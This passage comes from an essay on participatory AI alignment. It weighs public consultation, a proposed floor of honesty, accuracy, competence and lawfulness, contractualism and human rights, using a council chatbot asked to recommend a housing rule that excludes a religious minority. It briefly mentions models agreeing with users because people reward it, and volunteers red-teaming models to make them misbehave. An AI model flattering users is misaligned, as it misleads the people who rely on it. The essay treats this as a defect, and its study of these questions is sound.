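One reply is that people outside a company find faults that its staff miss, even if they have no power. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* argues that people with experience of a system's effects can improve the way researchers evaluate it. The withdrawn ChatGPT update is good evidence for this, because users noticed what OpenAI's own tests had missed. This gives a company a reason to listen to people, but it doesn't justify calling the result democratic.

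*Experimental Publics* makes a similar distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback in public *red-teaming*, where volunteers try to make a model misbehave. It connects the distinction to an American argument of the 1920s, in which the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could direct complicated public business, while the philosopher John Dewey thought that people affected by a problem could become a capable public by discussing it. A volunteer who finds 50 bugs helps the developer in a way Lippmann could accept, but Dewey would want to know whether the volunteers had any part in deciding what counted as a bug.

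Another reply is that evidence from the public can give people power that nobody granted them. Dai and colleagues report that FairFare, a project that collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation. The effect depends heavily on how the evidence is used. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at the complaints together. They also argue that consent to be governed has to continue after a system launches, so people need a way to withdraw it. A reporting form doesn't give them one if the company running it may ignore the reports.

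Giving people more decision-making power isn't always better for them. Mushkani warns of unpaid work and consultation fatigue, and few residents want a binding vote on minor details like the chatbot's opening hours. LaCroix points out that even when people agree on a fair way to decide, they can still end up with a system that optimizes a poor measure of what they wanted, or one they can't inspect.

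The critics seem right about what a council may claim for a consultation that has no power, but the replies show that such a consultation can still be worth holding. Before consulting anyone, a council could publish which decisions are still open, what kind of answer would change its plan, and who can overrule the result. If no answer could change anything, it should describe the exercise as research.

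### A floor beneath preferences

Giving a community real power raises the opposite worry about how it may use that power. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan want factual accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness to hold whatever a community prefers. Everything else can vary. An adviser may adapt its language and manners to local custom, and it may take sides on real trade-offs, for instance by assuming that grown children will care for their parents where most people expect it.

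Kazeev and Phan argue that developers have already decided not to copy some human preferences. Developers treat a model's habit of agreeing with its users as a defect, although people reward it. AI companies also publicly reject some common values. For example, roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Matching local opinion would require a model to endorse physical punishment in some places, so a model that refused would be applying a limit. Kazeev and Phan would rather developers stated their limits openly.

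They add that values and institutions reinforce each other. Where everyone expects jobs to go to people with connections, an AI that helps applicants find connections strengthens the system that made them necessary. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common. Because people can report a practice they detest, this is better evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to aspirations than that majorities hold bad values.

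Competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, is the goal, and the other three parts of the floor limit how the system may pursue it. The council's chatbot could write a persuasive leaflet for the park, but it couldn't invent a quotation from a grateful resident or exaggerate a treatment's chances to keep a patient taking it, even if the lie would help. If a law requires it to leave something out, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the restriction if it can. Lawfulness here means rules that apply predictably to everyone, so it doesn't require obedience to every statute.

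Critics could object that this floor is itself a product of one culture, the modern West. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition, but argue that each item can be judged by a standard other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by how predictably rules apply.

The reply works best for accuracy, because whether the site floods doesn't depend on who is asking. It works less well for lawfulness, because researchers can measure how impersonally officials apply rules, but not whether impersonal rules should come before loyalty to one's family. Competence depends on which results people want, and Kazeev and Phan agree that choosing among contested goals is a value judgement. They also accept that a model strict enough to scold people for sales talk would lose its users, and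 they would settle for more honesty than the surrounding society practises. The floor is therefore less fixed than "non-negotiable" suggests, though Kazeev and Phan propose publishing it in numbered versions that affected communities can challenge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the concerns about exclusionary majorities, oppressive norms and adaptive preferences, but they look to agreement for a solution. Their view is a form of *contractualism*, which holds that acceptable rules are those the people living under them could agree to. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule fails if someone could reasonably reject it. The test compares the strongest individual objection to a rule with the strongest individual objection to each alternative, so a thousand people's small annoyances don't add up to outweigh one person's ruined life.

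Nobody can negotiate every chatbot answer with everyone it affects. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use approximations of the ideal agreement that take less effort when time and information are short. An adviser might follow an established rule for routine questions and compare objections fully only for decisions that could leave someone homeless. Kazeev and Phan raise a more basic problem: if the parties to a negotiation hold values that violate the floor, they may agree on something terrible, and the procedure will then appear to justify it. This is a strong argument against real bargaining. It is weaker against Scanlon's test, under which a prejudiced objection needn't count as reasonable, but someone then has to judge what is reasonable.

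Human rights offer a partial answer, because they put some of those judgements in writing and give people courts to appeal to. Ratto and colleagues want rights-based limits, among other constraints, to govern which perspectives a system may present, weight or act on. Rights face the cultural objection too. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but eight abstained, and much of the world was under colonial rule and had no vote. But people with little power in many cultures have since relied on rights against their own governments, which is some evidence that the idea isn't only Western. Rights are also general and can conflict, as freedom of expression and privacy often do.

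### When 70 residents want to exclude ten

Suppose the town decides to build flats, and the council asks its chatbot to recommend a rule for who can rent them. Seventy residents want to reserve the flats for people with a grandparent born in the town. Ten residents belong to a religious minority whose families arrived in the past 30 years, so the rule would exclude all of them, including a family in a damp and overcrowded flat. If each of the 70 gains 0.2 from the rule and each of the ten loses 1, the gains total 14 and the losses 10. A system that maximises total benefit would recommend the rule, and so would one that follows the majority.

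The floor would stop part of this. The chatbot couldn't repeat a false rumour that the minority causes crime, it would have to say plainly whom the rule excludes, and it couldn't help the council evade the law if the law forbids the rule. But if the law allows the rule, nothing in the four standards clearly forbids recommending it, because it is open, predictable and the same for every applicant. Kazeev and Phan would surely want the chatbot to refuse, since they say an AI shouldn't endorse caste segregation. Yet they also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, and they let AI adapt to local values where no benchmark favours one side and the floor holds. To justify the refusal, they need a further principle about equal standing, which would be just the kind of value they hoped to avoid relying on.

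Contractualism deals with the case more directly. Under the grandparent rule, the family in the damp flat can never qualify. An alternative would give points for housing need and some for years spent living or working in the town. Most of the 70 could object only that they might wait longer, which is a much weaker objection than the family's. The chatbot should therefore recommend the points system. But this result depends on comparing reasons. If the council instead asked the residents to bargain until they reached a deal, the 70 could wait, and the family might accept a bad offer because it needs to move.

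Unlike either theory, human rights law gives the ten a way to challenge the rule if the chatbot and the council both get it wrong. Many legal systems treat a rule that looks neutral but mainly burdens a religious or ethnic group as discrimination unless the authority can justify it. A court might strike down the grandparent rule but still allow some preference for local people, so the council itself would have to decide how many points to give them.

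The chatbot should report that 70 residents support the rule and that many of them fear their children will have to leave. That fear is a good reason to include points for local ties. But the chatbot should decline to recommend the rule and say why. Mushkani asks that anyone who excludes a position identify what is excluded, give grounds in rights or safety, record who had the authority to decide, and provide a way to appeal. The council would do well to write its limits before any dispute begins, when no resident can be sure of being in the majority.

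Such limits shouldn't give every displeased minority a veto. If a town built a playground that ten residents opposed because of the noise, they would lose some quiet, and the council could offer them a fence or shorter opening hours. An ordinary vote could settle the matter because they would keep their homes and their equal standing in the town.
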